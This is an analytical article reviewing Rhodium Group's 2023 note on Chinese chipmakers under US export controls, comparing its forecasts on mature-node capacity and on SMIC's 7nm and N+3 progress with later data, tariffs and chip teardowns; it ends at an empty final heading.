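# "Running on Ice": Rhodium Group's 2023 analysis of Chinese chipmakers under US export controls

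## The October 2022 controls and what the 2023 note said

*Running on Ice: China's Chipmakers in a Post-October 7 World* is a March 2023 research note by Rhodium Group about the prospects of Chinese chipmakers under US export controls. On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department cut China off from the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence and from much of the machinery needed to make advanced chips of any kind. *Running on Ice* said that Chinese chipmakers and their state backers would next invest in older kinds of chips, which the controls did not reach, and that success there might lead to further controls.

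### Nodes, factories and light

A chip is a piece of silicon that carries tiny electrical switches called transistors. A modern chip holds billions of them in about a square centimetre. A factory for the newest kind can cost more than $30 billion, according to *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank ITIF. Manufacturers name each generation of production methods, or process node, in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). A smaller number means more transistors in the same area, but the parts of a 7nm chip need not measure 7nm. Apple's A4 phone processor, made at 45nm, had 149 million transistors, and its A16, made at 4nm, has 16 billion.

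US law treats nodes of 28nm or larger as mature, which the industry also calls legacy or trailing-edge. The October 2022 rules set the threshold for advanced logic chips, which do the computing, at 16/14nm or below. Regulators classify DRAM, the memory that holds data while a device is working, by half-pitch, a spacing between features. They classify NAND flash, the memory that stores data for the long term, by its number of layers, because its memory cells are stacked.

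Chip companies also differ in whether they design chips, make them, or do both. A foundry, such as TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in China, makes chips to other companies' designs. Its customers are often fabless companies, which design chips but own no factories. An integrated device manufacturer (IDM), such as Texas Instruments, designs its own chips and makes them in its own plants. A country can therefore have plenty of chip factories but almost no foundries for its fabless companies to hire. "Running on Ice" described the United States as being in roughly that position for older chips.

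Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns with light onto silicon discs called wafers. Most of these machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light prints finer features, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, as RSIS (2022), a Singapore research school, noted. ASML has never sold one to China. Chinese factories could still import DUV machines in early 2023, Asia Times (2023) reported, though Dutch and Japanese restrictions were coming. Engineers can print finer patterns than a DUV machine normally allows by splitting one pattern into several coarser exposures, a technique called multi-patterning, but this costs more and spoils more chips.

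Rhodium Group's October 2022 note, *Freeze-in-Place*, pointed out that the same DUV machine can serve a 14nm production line or a 22nm one. That flexibility complicates export rules, because a regulator who wants to stop the 14nm line but not the 22nm line has to consider where the machine is going as well as what it is.

### The rules of 7 October 2022

The rules restricted sales of certain chips, sales of certain equipment, and work by Americans.

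The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), covers chips that can exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and have a computing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of each operation. Selling such a chip to China required a licence, which officials would normally refuse. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the likely reason for requiring both conditions. Developers of large AI models link many chips together in data centres, so the data-rate condition covers the chips they need but not a powerful chip in a games console.

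The chip rule also applied to foreign factories that used US software or machinery, which in practice meant every advanced factory in the world. TSMC could no longer make chips for Chinese designers if the chips met both thresholds. It could still make their other chips, unless the designer was on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which exports need a licence.

On equipment, the department named some machines that no buyer in China could have without a licence. It then added a much wider control based on use. An exporter needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if the exporter knew that it was going to a Chinese plant making advanced chips. The press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), lists the thresholds:

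- logic chips at 16/14nm or below that use non-planar transistors (a three-dimensional design)
- DRAM at 18nm half-pitch or less
- NAND with 128 layers or more

Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while officials would judge those for foreign-owned plants in China case by case. A machine that an exporter could ship to a 28nm factory without a licence needed one if it was going to SMIC's 14nm line. Parts for Chinese companies trying to build their own chipmaking machines also needed licences.

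The rule on people was the most unusual of the three. "US persons", meaning American individuals as well as companies, needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, even if the goods they shipped or serviced contained nothing American. According to RSIS, ASML told its US employees on the day the rules came out to stop serving customers in China until further notice.

Officials justified the controls on military grounds. They argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion" mixes civilian and defence industry so thoroughly that a seller often cannot tell who will use a product. Rhodium Group said the aim for the chip industry was to "freeze in place" China's abilities by targeting chokepoints in design software and manufacturing equipment. It listed three other objectives: slowing Chinese high-performance computing, making it easier to blacklist Chinese companies, and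 pressing allied governments to follow. CSIS saw a harsher aim, arguing that Washington no longer wanted just to keep China a couple of generations behind but to push Chinese manufacturing below the level it had already reached. The controls would fail as a freeze if SMIC advanced, and as a rollback even if it stayed at its current level.

*Freeze-in-Place* also estimated that about 90% of China's leading-edge capacity was in memory and only about 10% in logic, so the memory makers had the most to lose. This estimate explains much of what the firm wrote five months later. US equipment makers, by contrast, stood to lose $1.4 billion to $3 billion a year under a narrow application of the rules, or 9% to 19% of their sales in China. Most of their Chinese business would continue because it did not involve advanced chips made by Chinese companies.

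### Who wrote the note, and for whom

The PDF edition of *Running on Ice*, by Kleinhans, Goujon and colleagues (2023), is dated 31 March 2023 and headed "China Corporate Advisory". Reva Goujon and Lauren Dudley worked at Rhodium; Jan-Peter Kleinhans and Julia Hess worked at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a think tank in Berlin. According to Rhodium Group, Goujon is a director at the firm and leads client engagement for its China corporate advisory team. She previously led global analysis at the forecasting company Stratfor.

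The firm also put the text on its public website, but several passages address corporate readers, such as a manufacturer of cars or appliances wondering whether to buy Chinese chips and whether Washington will later make it regret the choice. This may be why "Running on Ice" devotes so many pages to market segments and possible regulation, and relatively few to engineering.

### The argument

"Running on Ice" began by acknowledging that the controls would hurt. Only a handful of companies design chips powerful enough to fall under the AI rule; the note's examples were Nvidia, AMD and the Chinese start-up Biren. By early 2023 Washington had an understanding with Japan and the Netherlands to restrict tools for making logic chips at 14nm and below. The note said these measures could severely limit China's ability to make leading-edge chips in quantity if they were rigorously enforced.

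Many Chinese designers, however, were far below the AI limit, and Rhodium Group worked through two examples. UNISOC, based in Shanghai, designs phone processors, and its best at the time was the T820. Horizon Robotics designs the Journey 5, a chip for self-driving cars. Both chips work with 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | Bits per operation | Score | Share of the 4,800 limit |
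|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNISOC T820 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 1.3% |
| Horizon Journey 5 | 128 | 8 | 1,024 | 21% |
| A chip exactly at the limit | 600 | 8 | 4,800 | 100% |

The phone chip would have to become 75 times as powerful to reach the limit. The car chip would have to become almost five times as powerful, and its makers compete partly on computing power. To fall under the controls, though, it would also have had to meet the data-rate condition, which matters much more in a data centre than in a car. "Running on Ice" concluded that such firms could compete internationally for years, but warned that Washington might move the limit at any time. Washington did so within seven months, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced new rules on 17 October 2023. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the new rules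 covered less capable chips and more types of equipment.

Rhodium Group's central argument is that many chips do not need small transistors. Power semiconductors, which switch and convert electric current, gain little or nothing from a newer node. The same is true of analog chips and microcontrollers, the small single-chip computers inside washing machines, cars and medical devices. For these products, 28nm or even 90nm can be the state of the art. Rhodium Group expected Chinese foundries to add a lot of capacity at such nodes, and supported this forecast with factory counts.

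Capacity alone does not win customers, so "Running on Ice" looks at particular markets. In microcontrollers, five suppliers took 82% of worldwide revenue in 2021, and no Chinese company was in the top ten. Buyers choose on features, price and software, and programmers who know one supplier's software are slow to leave it. GigaDevice, the largest Chinese supplier, got around this by making chips that can often directly replace those of the European firm STMicroelectronics. During the pandemic shortage, STMicroelectronics was quoting waits of a year or more, and GigaDevice's microcontroller revenue rose from $122 million in 2020 to $363 million in 2021. But a shortage is about the best condition for an imitator, so this growth is weak evidence of how GigaDevice would do in a glut.

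Cars were a harder market. Carmakers demand safety certification, expect defect rates of around ten parts per billion and need suppliers to support a chip for years. Chinese chips mostly did simple jobs such as moving seats or running water pumps. "Running on Ice" still saw an opening for Chinese chipmakers, because Chinese brands held more than 80% of the country's electric-car market and had reason to buy domestic chips in case US controls expanded. An electric car also contains over $1,000 worth of chips, compared with about $330 for a conventional one.

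"Running on Ice" treated phone processors separately because they are far below the AI limit but depend heavily on small transistors. UNISOC's share of the world market had risen from under 3% in 2019 to over 10% in 2022, partly because earlier US sanctions had crippled its rival Huawei. UNISOC was free to design and sell its T820 chip, but it depended on TSMC in Taiwan to make it, on a 6nm process that uses EUV. Rhodium expected no domestic replacement, a judgement that SMIC's 7nm chips would soon cast doubt on.

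The last step of the argument concerns how Washington might respond. The October rules had covered memory chips that were already close to commodities, and Rhodium Group wrote that the rules had knocked YMTC, China's main maker of NAND flash, out of the competitive market. If officials could stretch a national security case that far, they might also stretch it to microcontrollers or car chips. US policymakers were already publicly worried about China's "coercive leverage" as a supplier of basic inputs. "Running on Ice" reviewed the available instruments, including more Entity List designations, wider product controls, conditions on US chip subsidies and investment screening. It also gave a reason for restraint, which was that allied governments had little interest in controls on commodity chips, and if Washington acted alone, foreign competitors could pick up the business that American firms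 gave up.

### The "dark forest"

The note closes with an image from Luo and Li (2023), who wrote in *Strengthen Building of Basic Reach Capacity for Semiconductor Research*, an article in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, that the United States had turned off the "lighthouse" and left China in a "dark forest". Li Shushen was a vice president of the academy and Luo Junwei a researcher at its semiconductor institute. According to Asia Times, they argued that design software came with process design kits, which tell a designer what a given factory can make and draw on decades of basic research. While Chinese companies could buy the kits, they argued, officials and managers assumed that they could do without the research.

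Luo and Li wanted China to respond with fundamental science, including work on new materials and techniques, and to build a stock of patents that would give it some leverage, according to a Bloomberg report on TechCentral. Rhodium Group accepted their diagnosis but forecast that China would be tempted to take the easier path into mature chips, because basic research is slow and budgets were tight. Li Guojie, whom Asia Times described as the academy's chief scientist, had recommended that path in October 2022, writing that China should concentrate on 28nm to 55nm chips.

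Two figures support the pessimistic part of the passage. China had committed around $150 billion to its chip industry for 2014 to 2030, but Chinese firms still made only about 7% of the chips the country consumed, against an official target of 70% by 2025. The spending figure matches the "well over $150 billion" in *Taking Stock of China’s Semiconductor Industry* (2021), published by the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US industry lobby.

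The 7% figure agrees with an estimate for 2021 by the market research firm IC Insights, which van Gerven reported in *China still falls far short of homegrown IC production targets* as 6.6% of a $186 billion market. This is a share by value, and since mature chips are cheap, a share by number of chips could be quite different. It also excludes foreign-owned factories in China, which bring production in the country to $31.2 billion, or about 17% of the market. China was far from 70% on either measure, but the failure looks less extreme when foreign-owned factories are included.

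### What the note committed its authors to

Five expectations in the text are definite enough to check against later events:

- Chinese chipmakers would add a large amount of capacity at mature nodes.
- US restrictions could spread to older chips.
- Chinese designers of phone processors would stay dependent on foreign foundries.
- More money and poached talent would be unlikely to close the large gap in advanced chips.
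- YMTC was out of the competitive memory market.

Some claims in "Running on Ice" are easier to prove wrong than others. The capacity forecasts have numbers and dates. The expectation about US policy is worded only as a "could", so it is hard to disprove. The sentence on YMTC presented something as having already happened, so the test is whether it lasted.

The published text of "Running on Ice" does not discuss equipment stockpiling and contains little about Chinese-made tools. Rhodium Group covered both in later notes. CSIS had already observed in its analysis of the October rules that China was buying far more machines than expected demand required. A chipmaker with imported machines in storage can keep adding production lines for some time after a ban, at mature nodes and possibly at advanced ones.

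## Fab counts: forecasts of China's mature-node capacity and what followed

Rhodium Group based its capacity forecasts on a count of chip factories, or fabs, from the World Fab Forecast, the trade body SEMI's database of existing and announced fabs. It took the figures as of 14 March 2023, excluded memory, and added up each country's capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of silicon wafers its fabs can begin to process each month.

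The database lists only the most advanced node at each fab. A plant that makes 20nm, 45nm and 90nm chips may therefore count as a 20nm plant, and its 90nm capacity drops out of the total for older chips. It is unclear from the totals whether this overstates or understates China's share.

The forecasts also assume that companies will build every plant they have announced. This probably biases the forecasts upward, since companies sometimes cancel chip projects. The forecasts leave out any plant announced after March 2023, which biases them downward because five years is long enough to announce a fab and build it.

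### Reworking the forecasts

Rhodium Group divided older chips into two groups. The 20-45nm group matters most for microcontrollers, and the 50-180nm group for power chips, sensors and connected household devices. Rhodium estimated that China had around 30% of world capacity at 50-180nm and could reach 35% within five years. Within a decade, China might have 46% of the foundry capacity at those nodes. China was due to add 900,000 wafer starts a month over three to five years, compared with 1.1 million in the rest of the world.

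The chart behind these figures shows 3.54 million wafer starts a month for China and 7.16 million for everyone else, including planned fabs. China's share is therefore 33%, slightly below the 35% in the text. Without the planned additions, China has about 2.64 million of 8.70 million, or 30%. The gap between 33% and 35% is too big to come from rounding, but it hardly changes the forecast. The growth rates differ more than the shares do, with China planning to expand by about a third and the rest of the world by less than a fifth.

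The 46% is a share of foundry capacity only, so it excludes plants that make chips for their owners, such as those of Texas Instruments. Rhodium's figures for Taiwan allow a rough estimate of China's share of all capacity. Taiwan's 1.30 million wafer starts, nearly all in foundries, were forecast to make up 24% of the foundry total, which implies a total of about 5.4 million, or half of all 50-180nm capacity. China's 46% would then be about 2.5 million, less than a quarter of the world's capacity at those nodes.

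Press coverage missed the distinction. In *'De-Americanize'*, a New York Times article from spring 2023, Che and Liu reported that China could account for roughly half of world production capacity for a class of mature chips. Kleinhans told them this was "a choke point that can be exploited". That worry is reasonable for a fabless company, which has to hire a foundry, but much less so for a company with its own fabs.

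Rhodium presents a forecast as a current figure in its key takeaways, where it states that 80% of foundry capacity for 20-45nm chips "is located" in China and Taiwan. In the body of the note, it projects that the two will reach close to 80% only after the planned fabs open, in three to five years. The takeaways also put their share of foundry capacity at 50-180nm at around 70%. This looks like the same mistake, because 70% is the sum of China's projected 46% and Taiwan's projected 24%.

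### What later counts found

Rhodium Group's May 2024 follow-up, *Thin Ice*, puts China's share of world legacy chip production at about 31% at the end of 2023, up from 17% in 2015. It puts China's share of planned expansion at 55%, or 4 million wafer starts a month compared with 3.3 million elsewhere.

The four million figure is not directly comparable with the 900,000 from a year earlier. *Thin Ice* covered all nodes of 28nm or larger and converted capacity into 200mm wafers, so each 300mm wafer counted as 2.25. The 2023 charts give no wafer size. China's share of the planned additions is a safer comparison. It was 45% at 50-180nm in the 2023 note and 55% for all legacy chips in *Thin Ice*.

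The Federal Reserve's *Developments in Chinese Chipmaking* puts China's share of capacity at 28nm and above at 30.2% in the third quarter of 2023, very close to Rhodium's starting point. The Fed's economists also used SEMI's database, so their figure is a check on Rhodium's arithmetic but not on the underlying data. They counted by country of production, so a Taiwanese-owned fab in China counts as Chinese. In their data, spending on fab construction in China rose from $8.3 billion in 2022 to $13.8 billion in 2023, which is some evidence that companies were building the fabs they had announced.

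| Count or forecast | What it covers | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, March 2023 | All capacity at 50-180nm, without memory | 30% |
| Rhodium Group, within five years | The same, with announced fabs | 35% in the text, 33% from the chart |
| Rhodium Group, within a decade | Foundry capacity at 50-180nm | 46% |
| Federal Reserve, third quarter of 2023 | Capacity at 28nm and above | 30.2% |
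| Rhodium Group, end of 2023 | Production of legacy chips | 31% |
| TrendForce forecast for 2027 | Legacy capacity | 39% |

The last row is a projection by the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, which Rhodium Group quoted in *Thin Ice*. It suggests that the 2023 forecast was too cautious. Rhodium's two node groups together give China 5.51 million of 17.10 million wafer starts, or 32%, even if every announced fab is built. TrendForce expected China to reach 39% about a year sooner. Some of the gap may come from definitions, since Rhodium's range begins at 20nm and excludes memory, but Chinese companies probably also kept announcing fabs after March 2023. Rhodium's five-year forecast runs to 2028 and its ten-year forecast to 2033, so neither can be fully checked yet.

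### Customers for the new capacity

GigaDevice was Rhodium Group's best example of a Chinese company winning customers. Its microcontroller revenue tripled during the pandemic shortage, but it still had less than 2% of the $20 billion world market in 2021. The five largest suppliers also benefited from the shortage, and their sales grew by 22% to 35%, according to Rhodium's chart.

Espressif, another Chinese designer, grew by 67% with original chips that have Wi-Fi and Bluetooth built in. TSMC makes them in its 40nm process. A Chinese designer can grow quickly without using Chinese fabs, so forecasts of market share and capacity need separate tests.

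*Thin Ice* offered a useful way to tell which markets Chinese suppliers would enter first, based on how easily buyers can switch to another maker's chips. Analog and power chips are easier to replace than microcontrollers because they generally aren't tied to their maker's software. The self-sufficiency rates that Rhodium Group collected from Chinese research firms fit this pattern only loosely. Chinese companies supplied 23% of the country's power chips in 2021 but just 14% of its analog chips in 2022.

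Car chips were a harder market, partly because a supplier has to support a chip for much of a car's roughly 15-year life. Some Chinese carmakers had invested in ChipON, one of more than 20 Chinese companies developing microcontrollers for cars. But Guangzhou Automobile, a state-owned carmaker, bought 90% of its chips abroad in early 2023, Che and Liu reported. It aimed to eventually buy all of the roughly 1,000 chips in each car from Chinese suppliers.

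By 2026 the split between the two kinds of chips had become clearer. SMIC told investors in its *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026) that Chinese firms were selling analog chips, image sensors and power devices in volume to car and industrial customers. It said Chinese fabs had obtained automotive-grade certification and their products were gradually replacing imports, but foreign companies still dominated microcontrollers and the more complex processors that control whole groups of a car's functions. SMIC has an incentive to promote Chinese chips, so its admission about microcontrollers is fairly credible.

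SMIC's sales also shifted toward industrial and automotive customers, who accounted for 10.6% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and 16.5% a year later, according to SMIC (2026). Because total revenue rose too, sales to this group more than doubled. SMIC doesn't separate cars from factory equipment, so the figures don't show how much of the growth came from carmakers.

### Were the factories idle?

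Critics of the Chinese expansion feared that it would produce far more capacity than anyone needed, and that owners of underused fabs would then sell chips at almost any price and drive foreign competitors out of business. This was plausible because most of a fab's costs are for the building and the machines, so an owner with spare capacity gains from taking nearly any order that covers materials and labour.

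*Thin Ice* put the industry's ideal utilisation rate at around 80% and defined overcapacity as production well below that level, sustained by state investment. Rhodium Group judged in 2024 that the evidence for overcapacity by this definition was inconclusive. Utilisation at SMIC, Hua Hong and the newer foundry Nexchip was moving towards the world average, but Chinese foundries had spent far more on new capacity relative to their sales than foreign ones between 2015 and 2022.

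SMIC's utilisation has since risen well above 80%. It reached 90.4% in the third quarter of 2024, up 5.2 percentage points in three months, according to The Standard's *SMIC net jumps 58pc on record revenue*. TrendForce's *SMIC Posts 29% Year-on-Year Jump in Q3 Profit* (2025) puts it at 95.8% a year later. It was 93.7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to SMIC's filing, and 97.3% in the third, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026).

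| Quarter | SMIC's utilisation | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2024 | 85.2% | $1.90 billion | 13.9% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 90.4% | $2.17 billion | 20.5% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 92.5% | $2.21 billion | 20.4% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 95.8% | $2.38 billion | 22.0% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 93.1% | $2.51 billion | 20.1% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 93.7% | $3.01 billion | 25.3% |
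| Third quarter of 2026 | 97.3% | $3.19 billion | 29.9% |

The fear of idle fabs has not come true at SMIC, China's largest foundry, even as it added capacity. SMIC's capacity grew from 1,078,250 wafers a month in the first quarter of 2026 to about 1,117,000 in the third, in 200mm equivalents. The evidence is weaker for the industry as a whole, because SMIC is the best-established Chinese foundry and a newcomer with few customers could have much more idle capacity. SMIC also reports a single utilization rate for all its nodes, including its small advanced lines.

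The fear of a price war was better supported, at least for a while. *Thin Ice* cited a Chinese report from January 2024 that SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip were luring customers away from GlobalFoundries, PSMC and Samsung with lower prices. Their competitors reportedly responded by cutting prices by 10% to 30%. In November 2024, DIGITIMES noted that SMIC's gross margin trailed those of its peers even with utilisation above 90%, and attributed this to intense competition in China. A foundry can fill its fabs by selling cheaply, so a high utilisation rate doesn't rule out the harm that foreign producers complained about.

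Wafer prices were rising by 2026. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, announced higher prices for the third quarter and attributed the company's growth to demand for chips that support AI systems, according to Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026). Hua Hong's president gave a similar explanation for his company's record revenue. 凤凰网 estimated that SMIC earned an average of $1,008 per 200mm-equivalent wafer in the third quarter, 11% more than a year earlier, though part of the increase may reflect a shift to more expensive products.

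Rhodium's 2023 examples were household devices, cars and phones, but AI data centres are also driving this boom. They need power-management chips, controllers and specialty memory, many of which don't require advanced nodes. US restrictions may have added to the demand by leaving Chinese buyers with fewer alternatives. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, described SMIC as having a captive AI market. Zhao expects a severe capacity shortage in 2027 that will last until at least the middle of 2028, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. SMIC is raising prices, however, so it has an interest in forecasting a shortage. Overcapacity could also become a concern again if AI spending falls while the new fabs are still opening.

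Most of the extra output went to Chinese customers. China's share of SMIC's revenue rose from 84.1% in the second quarter of 2025 to 90.8% in the third quarter of 2026, while the American share fell from 12.9% to 7.8%. In *Thin Ice*, Rhodium Group had written that fears of a glut might prove overblown if Chinese demand absorbed the new capacity. Even in that case, foreign chipmakers can lose sales to SMIC without any cheap chips reaching Europe or America.

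### US measures on older chips

"Running on Ice" did not include import tariffs in its list of measures against older chips. *Thin Ice* came closer, describing trade sanctions under one of two laws as the most likely route. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative respond to unfair foreign practices, usually with tariffs. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds.

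The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened a Section 301 investigation into China's production of "foundational" chips, another name for legacy chips, on 23 December 2024, about seven months after *Thin Ice* appeared. The investigation also covered chips inside cars, medical devices and other products, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *USTR Schedules Additional Section 301 Tariffs on Chinese Semiconductors* (2025). Exactly a year later, USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) found that China's targeting of the industry was unreasonable and burdened US commerce. It cited more than 100 Chinese industrial plans for semiconductors, which together set 170 numerical targets.

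The penalty from the legacy-chip investigation was a new tariff, which took effect at 0% on 23 December 2025 and will rise on 23 June 2027 to a rate the office has yet to announce. It is added to an existing tariff on Chinese semiconductors, which was 25% when *Thin Ice* appeared and is now 50%. So far, importers have paid more because of that increase than because of the new tariff.

The new tariff also differs in scope from the investigation. The 18 product categories in USTR's notice include processors, memory, diodes, transistors, wafers and purified silicon, with no limit by node. They don't include finished goods that contain Chinese chips. *Thin Ice* identified this as the main weakness of a chip tariff, because most chips are shipped to the United States inside electronic components. President Trump imposed a separate 25% tariff on certain semiconductors under Section 232 on 14 January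 2026. According to JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?*, that tariff also didn't affect products containing chips at that point.

Section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023 goes further in this respect by barring federal agencies from buying products or services that include chips from major Chinese chipmakers. For critical systems, it also covers contractors that use such chips. Congress passed it before "Running on Ice" came out, so the paper can't be credited with forecasting it. The restriction doesn't take effect until December 2027.

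Trade talks probably explain some of the tariff delay. JD Supra pointed out that an unannounced rate gives Trump something to bargain with. The two governments were still negotiating in November 2026, when China extended its suspension of a 24% tariff on American goods by two months, according to DIGITIMES's *China extends 24% US tariff suspension* (2026). The Star's *US proposes new tariffs on China a week after Trump-Xi summit* (2026) reported that Washington proposed new duties on China and 13 other economies later that month, after another Section 301 investigation. The Trade Representative has to announce the chip tariff rate by 24 May 2027.

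## Chip teardowns and output estimates: SMIC at 7nm and beyond

In "Running on Ice", Rhodium Group was much more pessimistic about advanced chips than about older ones. It wrote that Chinese designers of phone and self-driving chips would "remain heavily dependent on foreign-owned foundries", and it doubted that more money would close the large gap in cutting-edge chips.

Rhodium also thought that restrictions on design software would probably keep Chinese phone-chip designers at roughly 3nm. In August 2022 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, restricted software for designing gate-all-around transistors, the successor to the fin-shaped transistors in most advanced chips. From November 2022 American suppliers such as Synopsys and Cadence shipped Chinese customers versions of their software without that capability.

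For a company without access to TSMC, the foundry limit was far tighter than the software limit. UNISOC, whose biggest customers were the phone makers Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi, still had access, and TSMC made its flagship chip at 6nm. US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020, so it had the strongest reason to find a Chinese foundry. Most of the evidence against the forecast comes from Huawei's phones.

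### Making 7nm chips without EUV

Rhodium Group's *All In* pointed out in late 2023 that TSMC's first 7nm processes, from 2018 and 2019, used no EUV machines. Apple sold more than 116 million phones with chips from those processes in 2019. So a foundry could make 7nm chips in quantity with DUV machines, but it was less clear whether SMIC could, and at what cost.

In multi-patterning, the wafer goes through the DUV machine once for each part of the split pattern. The exposures have to line up almost perfectly, so the machine must position the wafer very precisely each time.

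Another version of the technique multiplies the lines from a single exposure. The factory prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the originals, which leaves two lines of film for each printed one. Repeating the process gives four. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) found signs of this in SMIC's newest process. Its transistor fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current, are about 32nm apart, which is consistent with lines printed 128nm apart and doubled twice.

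A 7nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each on a DUV machine, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (April 2026) by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. Each extra step takes machine time and could spoil the wafer. AEI estimated that Chinese plants use one and a half to two times as many machine hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

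The Dutch government already required licences for immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the image with a layer of water under the lens, if they could position a wafer to within 1.5nm. The US rules of October 2023 set the limit at 2.4nm, which also covered ASML's NXT:1970Ci, a machine two generations older than the oldest one the Dutch rules covered. The United States also claimed jurisdiction over such machines even if they contained nothing American, but it exempted countries with equivalent controls of their own.

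Rhodium Group expected critics to call the rules inevitably leaky. Washington had set the threshold for advanced chips at 16/14nm, which DUV machines can reach, rather than 5nm, where production depends much more clearly on EUV. The rules also came late, because SMIC had already bought many machines.

### What the teardowns found

In a teardown, analysts cut through a chip, photograph it under an electron microscope and measure the spacing of its transistors and wires. They can usually work out who made the chip and on which node by comparing these measurements with known processes. *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, by Abt on behalf of the Canadian teardown firm TechInsights, explains that analysts cannot tell which machines the factory used. They also cannot tell from a working chip how many faulty ones the factory threw away, how much each chip cost to make or how many the factory produced.

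The first evidence of 7nm production at SMIC came in July 2022, eight months before Rhodium's forecast in "Running on Ice", when news broke of a SMIC-made chip for mining bitcoin. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* described the chip as the most advanced SMIC product the firm had seen. Until then, the most advanced had been at 14nm. "Running on Ice" does not mention the chip.

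There were reasons to discount the finding. Mining chips are easier to make than phone processors because they don't need such dense on-chip memory, and Abt expected SMIC's 7nm output to be very limited. It was also debatable whether the process should be called 7nm. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, noted that its fins were further apart than in TSMC's 10nm process and that two other key spacings were the same.

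Huawei's Mate 60 Pro went on sale on 29 August 2023, five months after "Running on Ice", with a processor called the Kirin 9000S. TechInsights identified SMIC as the maker from features on the die. The die was more advanced than SMIC's 14nm chips but had larger features than 5nm chips, and the spacing of its gates, fins and lower wiring pointed to 7nm. The objection about mining chips did not apply to the Kirin 9000S, because it was a full phone processor with a 5G modem on the same piece of silicon.

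However, it was a poor test of the October 2022 controls. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* traced SMIC's work on this process, which SMIC calls N+2, back to at least early 2020, which means that much of the development was finished before the rules existed. The same analysis concluded that SMIC must have relied on American equipment, since every 7nm factory used it.

How Huawei designed the chip is disputed. American suppliers had been unable to renew Huawei's design software licences since 2020, and industry officials told CSIS that Huawei had most likely used pirated copies. Ahmad and Wagner instead regard the Kirin 9000S and its successors as proof that Huawei had its own design tools. In either case, the 3nm software limit did not affect Huawei, because its foundry was far from being able to make 3nm chips.

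SMIC's next manufacturing advance appeared in late 2025, in the Mate 80 phones. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found that SMIC had made their Kirin 9030 processor on a new process, N+3, whose features were still significantly larger than those of commercial 5nm chips. Ahmad and Wagner then compared the Kirin 9030 with a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on N6, TSMC's 6nm process.

| Measurement | SMIC N+3 | TSMC N6 |
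|---|---|---|
| Transistors per square millimetre | 113.4 million | 107.7 million |
| Spacing between gates | 57nm | 57nm |
| Height of a standard cell, the basic block of the layout | 228nm | 240nm |
| Spacing of the finest wires | 32.5nm | about 40nm |
| Patterning that fits the finest wires | Quadruple | Double |

The densities come from the size of typical circuit blocks, so they describe what the process can do, not how many transistors either chip has. They also rest on a handful of cross-sections. But the result matters for Rhodium's forecast. Rhodium illustrated China's dependence with UNISOC's flagship chip, which TSMC made on its 6nm process, and a Chinese foundry had caught up with that process in density without EUV.

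The Kirin 9030 still lagged in efficiency. Apple's low-power core ran 20% faster than the Kirin's main core while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it did more than five times as much computing per watt. Some of that gap is due to Huawei's core design, and Apple's chips are also made on much newer TSMC processes. Overall, Ahmad and Wagner judged that the Kirin 9030 Pro performed about as well as three-year-old Android flagships.

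Rhodium's judgement about the large gap therefore looks better than its judgement about foundries. In September 2023, CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* placed SMIC four to five years behind TSMC and argued that the lack of EUV put a "hard stop" on anything smaller than 7nm. N+3 is some evidence against a hard stop, though SemiAnalysis classes it as a third-generation 7nm process.

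Progress will probably get harder with each step. A TechInsights analyst expected N+3 to have "significant yield challenges" because of its tightly packed wires, according to 3DTested's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date*. Ahmad and Wagner estimated that SMIC's next process could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5nm. They thought each change it required was plausible, but expected making all of them together to be harder than moving from N+2 to N+3.

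Huawei is also trying to increase density by stacking circuits, a method it calls LogicFolding. *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026) reports Huawei's claims that its September 2026 processor has 55% more transistors in a given area at the same process node, and that the chip's main processor cores use 41% less power. The density figure is not evidence of better manufacturing at SMIC, because stacking two layers could in principle nearly double the number of transistors without any improvement in either layer. The power savings would still help Huawei if independent tests confirm them.

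### Whether Rhodium foresaw this

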